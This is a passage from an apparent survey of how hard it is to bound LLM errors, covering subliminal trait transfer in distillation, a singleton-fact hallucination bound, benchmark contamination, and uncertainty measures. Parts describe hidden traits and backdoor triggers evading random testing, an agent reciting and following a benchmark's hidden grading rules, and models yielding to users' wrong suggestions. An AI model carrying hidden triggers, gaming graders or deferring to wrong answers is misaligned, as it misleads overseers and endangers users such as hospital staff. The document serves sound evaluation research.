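An inspector reading those numbers would have seen nothing unusual. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the animal-loving teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the animal-loving teacher's about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The student must have learned from some difference between the two sets, but it was too faint for this classifier to detect reliably in individual lists.

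The effect varied widely. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that favored them. Gemma3-4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. Single-digit numbers carried more of the signal than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected them to carry less because there are fewer of them.

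Other experiments found the effect in more realistic data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, after filtering out anything related to the trait. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not measurably. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight new kinds of task. In summary writing, a preference for whales passed almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits may also be transmitted together, so a developer who checks a student only for the teacher's known trait may miss related ones.

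*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA, because they used LoRA too. If Nief and colleagues are right, the risk is lower for large developers that train all the parameters than for the many companies that adapt a model cheaply with LoRA.

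Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, including the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). A student trained with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." did not show the trait when they left that prompt out. This makes the channel unreliable for an attacker, but it also makes a hidden trait easy to miss, because a tester who leaves out the system prompt may see a normal model.

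Nearly all of these results concern favourite animals and people, and it is still unclear whether dangerous traits pass as easily through commercial training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also describes a method that identified and blocked the transfer of animal preferences without reducing task performance. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders seldom have.

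### Facts that appear only once

A model can state falsehoods even if every document in its corpus is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern would let anyone work them out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model, which has only been through pre-training, must have an error rate on arbitrary facts at least about as high as the fraction of them that appear exactly once in its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved a simpler version.

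Take a corpus with N statements of people's birthdays, all of them correct. The singleton rate is

sr = (number of people whose birthday appears exactly once) / N.

If N is 1,000 and 200 people appear once, sr is 0.2. If we remove one statement at random, the probability is 0.2 that it concerns one of those 200 people, whose birthday is then missing from the other 999. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20 percent of new statements will concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

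The model can only guess these people's birthdays. The proof treats each missing birthday as if it were picked at random after training ended. This doesn't affect the result, because the model never saw the date, and it shows that any guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A base model can avoid guessing, but pre-training encourages it to guess by rewarding it for matching the statistics of its corpus, where questions about birthdays are usually answered with a date. A model that matches those statistics well will also give dates for the 20 percent of people it has no information about, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

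To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier, which accepts a date as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. They test the classifier on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, and prove that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. For unseen people the classifier does no better than a coin toss. Its error rate is therefore at least about sr/2, and the model's is at least about sr. With all the correction terms, the result is

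error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with a probability of at least 99 percent. E is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own outputs and the training examples receive a probability above the threshold, and it is zero if the two shares are equal.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20 percent of birthday facts appear once. They expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20 percent of birthday facts, but the correction terms can lower this minimum considerably. With δ = 0, the formula gives 18 percent for 100 million statements and 7.7 percent for 1 million. For 10,000 statements the result is negative, so it sets no minimum error rate.

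The result assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the answers to different questions are unrelated, and that users' questions have the same distribution as those in the corpus. Real corpora contain mistakes and state facts in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to increase the error rate. Users who ask about obscure people more often than the corpus mentions them would also see more errors.

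Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the main relationship. The error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its errors. This is consistent with the formula, in which a larger δ lowers the minimum error rate.

### Abstention and the objections to the proof

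A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fails to match the statistics of its corpus, so its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because later training can teach a model to abstain. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point.

The later stages have not solved the problem, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10 percent sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on a set of short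 factual questions. One answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher than the other, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and no answer scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident of being right. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. Four leading models of late 2025 were told the scoring rule in advance, but at that penalty all had negative totals and would have scored higher by never answering.

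Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the claim about incentives. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, only continues patterns of text and has no way to detect that it lacks a fact. If so, better scoring could change the style of its answers but not the cause of its errors, and only an external checker could prevent those errors. A model must always produce some text, as they say, but that text can be "I don't know". The more cautious OpenAI model gave that answer more often, which reduced its errors. Their objection also doesn't affect the proof about base models, which makes no assumption about the type of network.

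*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism of Kalai and colleagues, who name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate the two experimentally. Experiments are therefore still needed to show how far new scoring rules would reduce errors.

Two other papers examine the assumptions of the earlier version. *Innovation* (2026) observes that one form of that bound gives no information once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts, unless one also assumes a certain regularity in the facts' probabilities. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, question the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In chemistry, existing knowledge makes some untested formulas more plausible than others. Their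 models correctly predicted more results they could not have seen when the materials science and genomics training data contained more facts that appeared only once. The bound is therefore most convincing for facts like birthdays and less so for subjects that allow good guesses.

### Why an outsider cannot calculate the bound

An evaluator who wants to use the formula needs to know sr, which requires counting how often each fact appears in the training corpus. A web search is a poor substitute because she doesn't know which pages the developer collected, filtered out or used more than once.

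Duplicates alone can change the result. If a corpus has 10 million birthday statements, and 2 million of them come from a site about obscure people who appear nowhere else, sr is 0.2. If the corpus also includes a copy of that site, each of those people appears twice and sr falls to zero, although the copy adds no new birthdays. The formula then no longer applies, because it assumes that the statements are independent draws. The evaluator would need to know whether the developer removed duplicates before counting.

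She also needs δ. Kalai and colleagues describe an easy way to estimate it by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs with those it assigns to samples of its training data, but this again requires the training data. Customers of a commercial service also usually get a model that has been through all the later stages, and the theorem does not limit that model's error rate.

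Even the exact figure would give only a minimum error rate, whereas bounding risk requires a maximum. A high sr for drug interactions would give a hospital reason not to trust the base model's answers about them, but a low sr would not show that the answers are safe, since models also make mistakes for other reasons.

### Test questions in the training corpus

So far the problem has been that testers don't try the prompts that fail. If the test questions are in the training corpus, testers try prompts on which the model does unusually well. This is called benchmark contamination, and it makes the measured error rate too low:

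measured error rate = (1 − ℓ) × e₁ + ℓ × e₂,

where ℓ is the share of test questions in the corpus, e₁ is the error rate on new questions and e₂ is the error rate on leaked ones. If 80 percent of the questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those right but 20 percent of new ones wrong, the measured error rate is 4 percent.

*Gaperon* (2025) added complete test sets to the training data of its French and English models late in training, which substantially affected their final performance. The researchers thought such heavy leakage was unlikely in practice, but they had no way to tell what data the developers of closed-data models had used.

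A year later, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found what looks like heavy leakage in a publicly released model. The paper tested four base models by giving them a few solved examples and one question from each of 20 benchmarks, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. It counted another test question as leaked only if that question was not in the input and the model wrote it out in full, with any options and the reference answer.

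Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the reference solutions. It also reproduced 85.4 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one programming problem it repeated the original author's misspelling of "example". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8 percent of HumanEval, while the other two models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, reproduced less than 10 percent.

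The audit then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last. The DeepSeek and Tencent models each lost less than 1.5 points.

These adjusted scores do not estimate ability, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92 percent of the leaked questions right and 86 percent of the others. On OpenBookQA, the figures were about 99 and 97 percent. Judging by these numbers, memorisation raised the scores only a little. But the matching rule was strict, so some of the other questions may also have leaked without the model reciting them perfectly.

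ERNIE solved all 164 problems in HumanEval, but only six of them showed no sign of leakage. Based on those six alone, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 39 percent. If none of the 164 had leaked, the bound would have been 1.8 percent.

Agents can remember a benchmark's grading rules as well as its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a study in which Schaeffer and Räuker tested the agent Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden programs. In 23 percent of its attempts, the agent stated grading rules that appeared only in those programs. Its predecessor never did. When the researchers changed a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

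The audit repeated the study with a related model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found possible signs of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without saying how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge produced the counts, so some cases may be false alarms, but the model is unlikely to have guessed all four ranges correctly.

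Small changes to familiar tasks also lowered scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8 percent of attempts at 89 programming tasks, but in 68.0 percent of attempts at modified versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The modified tasks may be harder, so these drops are weaker evidence of contamination than the recited answers.

All 20 benchmarks in the audit measure ability, not safety, but public lists of harmful requests, such as the 313 used in the repeated-sampling experiment, could have the same problem. If a developer's fine-tuning data included those requests paired with refusals, the test would partly measure memorization. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If 80 percent of the prompts had leaked, only the other 600 would count as evidence about new prompts, and the bound would be 0.5 percent. An outsider who doesn't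 know what share of the prompts leaked can't make this correction.

### Prompts that nobody has a reason to try

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions. An evaluator draws 10,000 prompts at random from last year's questions, and reviewers find none of the model's answers harmful. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is three per 10,000.

If the model has a backdoor, q(x) could be close to 1 for every prompt that contains the trigger. Nobody at the hospital knows the trigger, so it doesn't appear in last year's questions. The evaluator's bound stops holding when an attacker puts the trigger into a referral letter that the model has to summarise.

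Suppose the hospital had also fine-tuned the model on old staff replies about medication, many of them careless. The evaluator would check the model's answers about medication, but the side effects of the fine-tuning might appear instead when a nurse asks for advice about her own low mood, a kind of question that is rare in the sample. Or they might appear only with a particular system prompt, which the hospital could add months after the test to make the assistant friendlier.

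Questions about very rare diseases, by contrast, do appear in the sample. Each disease may come up only once in several years, but together such questions could make up 1 percent of the traffic, or about 100 of the 10,000 prompts. Suppose the model gives a dangerously wrong dose in 30 of them. A reviewer would have to find the one obscure page that gives the right dose to notice the error, and she has no reason to look for it if the wrong dose seems plausible. If the reviewers accept all 30 answers, the evaluator reports a bound of 0.03 percent when the true rate is at least 0.3 percent.

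To strengthen her evidence, she might add 5,000 questions from a public medical exam and find that the model answers every one correctly. If the exam was in the training corpus, this shows little beyond a low q(x) for the exam's own wording. She has no reason to reword a question the model has just answered correctly, but the hospital's staff will describe the same symptoms in their own words.

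## Measuring what a model does not know

The hospital's reviewers accepted 30 wrong doses because nothing about those answers looked doubtful. With a reliable measure of the model's ignorance, the hospital could send the doubtful answers to a pharmacist and use the rest. The rare-fact bound can't be used this way because it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures that score individual answers, and many of them derive from a formula that separates what the model doesn't know from what nobody could know.

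### Splitting the total uncertainty

The formula uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 for an answer that is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss.

Training data seldom determine exactly what a model's parameters, θ, should be, so many versions of the model are plausible. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the standard decomposition for a question x with answer y:

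H[y | x] = average over θ of H[y | x, θ] + I[y ; θ | x].

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the answer after averaging the probabilities from all the versions. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual versions, and it counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It is large when the versions disagree, and it counts as epistemic uncertainty.

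Two equally plausible versions of a model might disagree on a yes-or-no question, with one giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other giving it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each version has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because it gives one answer a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could remove by showing which version is right.

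If both versions give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but each version alone also has 1 bit of uncertainty. The epistemic term is therefore zero, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

That result is right for a coin toss but less convincing for whether an obscure person was born on an even-numbered day. If the corpus never mentions the birthday, every version may answer "yes" with a probability of about one half. The uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, although anyone with the birth certificate could remove it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore treats the decomposition as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

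### Why the formula is hard to apply

Developers normally train a large model once, which gives them a single θ. They can get several by building a deep ensemble, which means training the whole network repeatedly from different random starting points. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, but also as one of the most computationally demanding methods. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that no tractable estimator of the mutual information, which is the epistemic term, exists for models of this size, and uses an approximation based on variance instead.

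Asking one model the same question many times takes far less computation, but θ stays the same. The spread of the answers then estimates H[y | x, θ] for one version. In the formula, this belongs to the aleatoric term, and the epistemic term for a single version is zero by definition. But ignorance can also cause answers to vary, as in the earlier example of Rwanda's capital, so some researchers use the spread to measure epistemic uncertainty anyway. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. Readers therefore have to check which quantity an author means.

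When a model answers in free text, the entropy of its output includes uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer, a difficulty that yes-or-no questions don't have. Suppose a model is certain that the capital of Rwanda is Kigali but is equally likely to word the answer in any of four ways. The entropy of its text is 2 bits, although none of that uncertainty is about the answer.

Questions can be ambiguous, too. "When did the series The Office end?" may refer to the American or the British version. One family of methods asks a model to write several clarified versions of the question, answers each of them, and takes the aleatoric part to be

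entropy of all the answers − average entropy of the answers to each clarified question.

A well-informed model answers 2013 for the American series and 2003 for the British one, so the estimated ambiguity is 1 bit. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out that ignorance can distort this estimate. A model that knows only the American series may answer 2013 both times, which lowers the estimate to zero even though the question is just as ambiguous. The estimate can also be too high, if a model gives different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing. Nahum and colleagues call both distortions epistemic leakage.

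They propose to skip the answers and measure only how many different meanings the clarifications have. They tested this on three sets of ambiguous and clear inputs, which included questions about images and requests for database queries. Given one ambiguous and one clear input, their best method gave the ambiguous one the higher score 63 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the best method that used answers. Guessing would give 50 percent, so neither method detects ambiguity well. The new method needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

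### Whether the two kinds can be separated

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a clean separation between epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity. It estimated epistemic uncertainty from the variance across an ensemble and trained a separate output to represent ambiguity. The ensemble variance was higher for wrong predictions, while the ambiguity score was almost the same for right and wrong ones. The ambiguity score followed disagreement between the people who labelled the data, but only for datasets that recorded such disagreement. The models were also classifiers that predict a fixed list of concepts, not models that write text.

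Most recent work on language models is more sceptical of the division into two categories. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) finds it too crude, because a developer who wants to fix a problem needs to know whether it arose in the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) takes up Kirchhof and colleagues' criticism that the usual definitions contradict each other, and distinguishes ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the boundary between the two categories can shift while an agent is working. If a search tool returns unreliable results, the noise is aleatoric for the agent at that moment, but the agent may be able to reduce it by repeating the search or checking another source.

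Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, drop the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that it is often unclear, that it makes no difference to many applications, and that researchers calculate the same entropies either way. Nahum and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the two kinds call for different responses. A system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, and should consult a source if the model lacks the fact.

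For someone designing a chatbot, Nahum and colleagues have the better argument. The distinction matters less to an evaluator who wants to bound q(x), because a wrong dose does the same harm whether the model didn't know the dose or misunderstood which drug the nurse meant. The evaluator mainly needs a score that is high when the answer is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Such a score can be good in two different ways. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers with a confidence of 80 percent, about 80 percent should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and calculates

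ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

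A method can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly. If it reports a confidence of 60 percent every time, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it instead reports 99 percent for every right answer and 98 percent for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1. All the answers fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 98.6 percent and the accuracy is 60 percent, so the ECE is 0.386. An evaluator with some labelled answers can lower the ECE in the second case by rescaling the confidence, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Rescaling cannot raise the AUROC in the first case, because every answer has the same confidence.

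When errors are rare, even a score that is good at telling wrong answers from right ones leaves many errors in place. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong, and the score flags 60 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. Only about one flagged answer in nine is wrong. If the operator discards every flagged answer, the error rate among the rest falls from 1 percent to 0.42 percent. This is a worthwhile improvement, but the remaining rate is still far above one in a million.

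### Token probabilities

The measure that takes the least computation uses the token probabilities that the model already produces. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, took the geometric mean of the probabilities in each answer so that long answers would not automatically get low scores. Averaging can make an answer look more certain than it is. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99 have a joint probability of 0.59, but their geometric mean is 0.84.

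Huang and colleagues compared five base models with versions of the same models that had gone through the later stages of training. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 22,267 factual questions from the public sets TriviaQA and PopQA, with greedy decoding. An error counted as confident if the mean probability was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each. The later versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The expected calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

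Their counts also show how this affects a filter that keeps only answers with a score of at least 0.95. With that filter, the base version of Qwen3-8B would have answered 9 percent of the questions, and 2.6 percent of those answers would have been wrong. The later version would have answered 31 percent of the questions, and 26 percent of those answers would have been wrong. A stricter threshold might help the later version, but a threshold of 0.95 clearly doesn't ensure the same accuracy for both.

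The size of the increase is uncertain. The paper reports 1,768 confident errors for the later version of Qwen3-8B in one table and 924 in another. Chat formatting also accounts for some of the increase. When the researchers gave three of the later models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors fell by 47 to 83 percent, but the later models still made 4 to 14 times as many as the base models.

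Huang and colleagues attribute the rest partly to preference training. In a common method, direct preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. If Δ is the preferred answer's lead, measured relative to the model before this training, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

ln(1 + exp(−β × Δ)),

where β is a constant. With β = 1 this is 0.127 for a lead of 2, 0.018 for a lead of 4 and 0.0003 for a lead of 8. It never reaches a minimum, so training keeps pushing the lead up, even if the pair concerns a fact that the model has no knowledge of.

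The researchers therefore put a ceiling on the lead and lowered it for questions on which the earlier model was unsure. After eight passes through the training data, a Mistral model with the ceiling made 1,559 confident errors, 35 percent fewer than the 2,409 made by one without it. But after a single pass, the counts were 1,591 with the ceiling and 1,630 without it. The ceiling mostly prevented the damage from excessive training and removed few of the errors that were there at the start.

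### Stated confidence

A customer who can't see the token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary model answered about a third of the test questions correctly, yet stated a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6 percent of its errors.

They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the stated confidence p. A correct answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one earns −p². If the real chance of being right is c, the expected reward is

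c × (2p − p²) − (1 − c) × p² = 2cp − p²,

which is highest when p = c. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right expects 0.09 if it states 0.3, but −0.27 if it states 0.9. The honest number therefore earns the most.

The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of errors with a confidence above 0.7 fell to 3.9 percent. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. A model that stated a confidence of 0.358 every time could also have a low ECE, but its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), would be 0.230. The trained model's reported Brier score was 0.166, so it must have learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

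The method requires control over the training and a supply of questions with known answers. Its calibration is also an average over the test questions, so if the model states a confidence of 0.8 for the hospital's questions about rare diseases, the share it answers correctly may be quite different from 80%.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to handle answers that differ in wording but not in meaning, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The evaluator samples several answers to the same question. A second language model compares them in pairs and groups two answers together if each implies the other, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer. The evaluator then calculates the entropy, using each group's share of the answers as its probability. Some versions weight the answers by their token probabilities instead of counting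 them.

If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is

−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 1.16 bits.

The four wordings of "Kigali" all belong to one group, so their semantic entropy is 0, as it should be. Ten answers that all give the same wrong city also have a semantic entropy of 0.

Researchers have since compared semantic entropy with many other measures. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of twelve methods, found that they were better at catching blatant mistakes than the subtler errors of strong commercial models. In 2026 Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models, using tasks in general knowledge (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The ranking of the methods changed with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning.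 The best overall were Deg and EigV, two close relatives of semantic entropy. They also compare sampled answers in pairs, but they measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. Both need only the text of the answers.

Ou and colleagues also found that larger open models had lower uncertainty by every method, which is reassuring only if their errors became rarer to the same extent.

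### Probes on internal activations

A model's activations may contain signs of an error that are absent from its text. To look for them, a researcher collects questions with known answers, records the activations while the model answers, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether each answer is right. Probes may also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, small probes can distinguish questions nobody could answer from those a larger model could.

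To measure how much activations add to the other evidence, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's greedy answer was right. They started with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and added one kind of evidence at a time. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying popularity, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

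| Evidence used | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.768 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.773 |
| Also activations | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.774 |
| Also the contributions of single components | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.775 |

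The sampled answers already contain most of the useful information, and ordinary semantic entropy captured most of what the first classifier detected. Using activations noticeably improved the results for Qwen on PopQA but made little difference for Llama. On MMLU, each answer is a single letter, so there are no different wordings to group and all the scores are close together.

The classifiers learned from labelled answers of the same kind as those in the test. A hospital would need its own labelled answers, including wrong ones about rare diseases, which are the answers its reviewers failed to recognise as wrong. It would also need access to the model's activations, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

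### Errors that the model repeats

The scores above are averages over all questions, and for most of the errors, the model's answers vary between samples. But a model that has learned a false statement well, or has settled firmly on a guess, may repeat it every time. No measure based on sampling one model can then distinguish the error from knowledge, because the samples look the same in both cases.

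To examine how common this is, Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7 for every confident error. Models that had been through the later stages of training repeated the same false answer all ten times for 68.4 percent of these errors.

Getting the same answer ten times doesn't prove that the model always gives it. An answer with a probability of 0.9 has a 35 percent chance of appearing ten times in a row. More samples would reveal some variation behind these errors, but also behind many right answers, so the two would not necessarily become easier to tell apart.

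The same researchers report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for the later versions, barely better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy worked well on the same two question sets and, in one case, on the same Llama model. The 0.51 figure appears directly after the experiment on confident errors, so it may refer mainly to confident answers. Liang and colleagues also found that every kind of evidence became less informative as the model's confidence rose. Semantic entropy therefore seems useful across all questions taken together but weak when the model is confident, and 0.51 is probably too pessimistic as a general figure.

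Huang, Li and colleagues then tried to remove confident errors from Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it, while keeping at least 97 percent of the right answers. Taking a majority vote among ten samples removed 6.8 percent of the confident errors, and the best of their five methods, which compares the predictions of middle and late layers, removed 8.3 percent. Instructing the model to admit doubt removed 5.6 percent, but it also removed about a third of the right answers.

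A model can also give the same answer every time and still abandon it when a user suggests another. Guo, Yan and colleagues asked seven models questions with ten options, repeating each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. They then asked a version with four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and let the model switch to it. When all the earlier answers to a question had agreed, the models still switched in 10 to 29 percent of cases on average, depending on the subject, and GPT-5.4 switched in 6 to 17 percent. When the earlier answers had varied, the averages were 30 to 40 percent. Repeated answers were more stable than varying ones, but a nurse who suggests a wrong dose may still get the model to agree with her.

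Even the ideal decomposition can miss errors that are consistent across the training data. If the corpus gives the wrong dose on every page that mentions a drug, all plausible versions of the model will give that dose. Each version has an entropy of 0 and they all agree, so both terms of the formula are 0. The epistemic term measures the uncertainty that remains given the training data, assuming the data are correct. Outsiders can't check that assumption if they can't inspect the corpus.

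### Measures that partly escape the problem

A probe doesn't depend on variation between samples, so in principle it can detect an error that the model always repeats. Liang and colleagues found that adding activations helped most on confident errors. Huang, Li and colleagues are less hopeful. They converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities and found that, for right and wrong answers alike, no token had a clear lead until about the last 15 percent of the layers. They also found hardly any trace of the correct answer in the activations behind a confident error.

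These results are compatible. A model may process an unfamiliar name differently from a familiar one even if it doesn't have the right answer stored anywhere, and a probe could use that difference as a warning. But Huang, Li and colleagues also report that existing detectors failed to pick out confident errors, so it remains unclear how much a probe can help here.

Training a model to state its confidence also avoids dependence on sampling, because the reward depends on whether the answer was right, not on how often the model repeats it. If its answers about obscure people were usually wrong during training, the model can learn to state low confidence in all such answers. It can't learn this about subjects on which the trainers' answer key is wrong or missing.

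Rewording the question takes only a few extra requests and works with any model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from errors that persist in every version tried. If an answer changes with the wording, the operator has a warning that repeating the original question would not have given, but errors that persist in every version still look like knowledge. According to the paper, the classification depends on the set of rewordings, since a larger set may turn up a correct answer to a question the model had previously got wrong in every version.

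Asking a second model costs at least twice as much, and it helps only where the two models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. They give the same wrong answer to 60 questions because they learned from the same pages, and each makes 40 errors on questions the other gets right. Comparing their answers flags those 80 questions for review. The models agree on the other 920, so the hospital would use those answers without checking. Sixty of them, or 6.5 percent, would be wrong, and nothing in either model's output would distinguish them from the 860 correct ones.

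## Measuring uncertainty about a model's reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives the hospital's pharmacist more to examine than the dose alone. She would want to know how uncertain the model was at each step, how much its reasoning would vary on another run, and whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. A model might write every step with near certainty and reach the same dose in all 100 runs, yet take that dose from an old note in the prompt that does not appear in its written reasoning.

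### How unsure the model is at each step

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* measures uncertainty at every token of a chain of thought, in three ways. If p is the probability of the token that the model chose, then

committal uncertainty = p × (1 − p),

which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Distributional uncertainty is the entropy over the whole vocabulary. The two can differ. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one rival has the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If 50 rivals have 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.8 bits, although the committal uncertainty is 0.25 both times.

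The third measure approximates epistemic uncertainty, which would normally take several trained versions of the model to measure. The researchers calculate how much p would change if each parameter moved slightly, then use the squared length of this gradient to estimate how much p would vary across plausible versions of the model.

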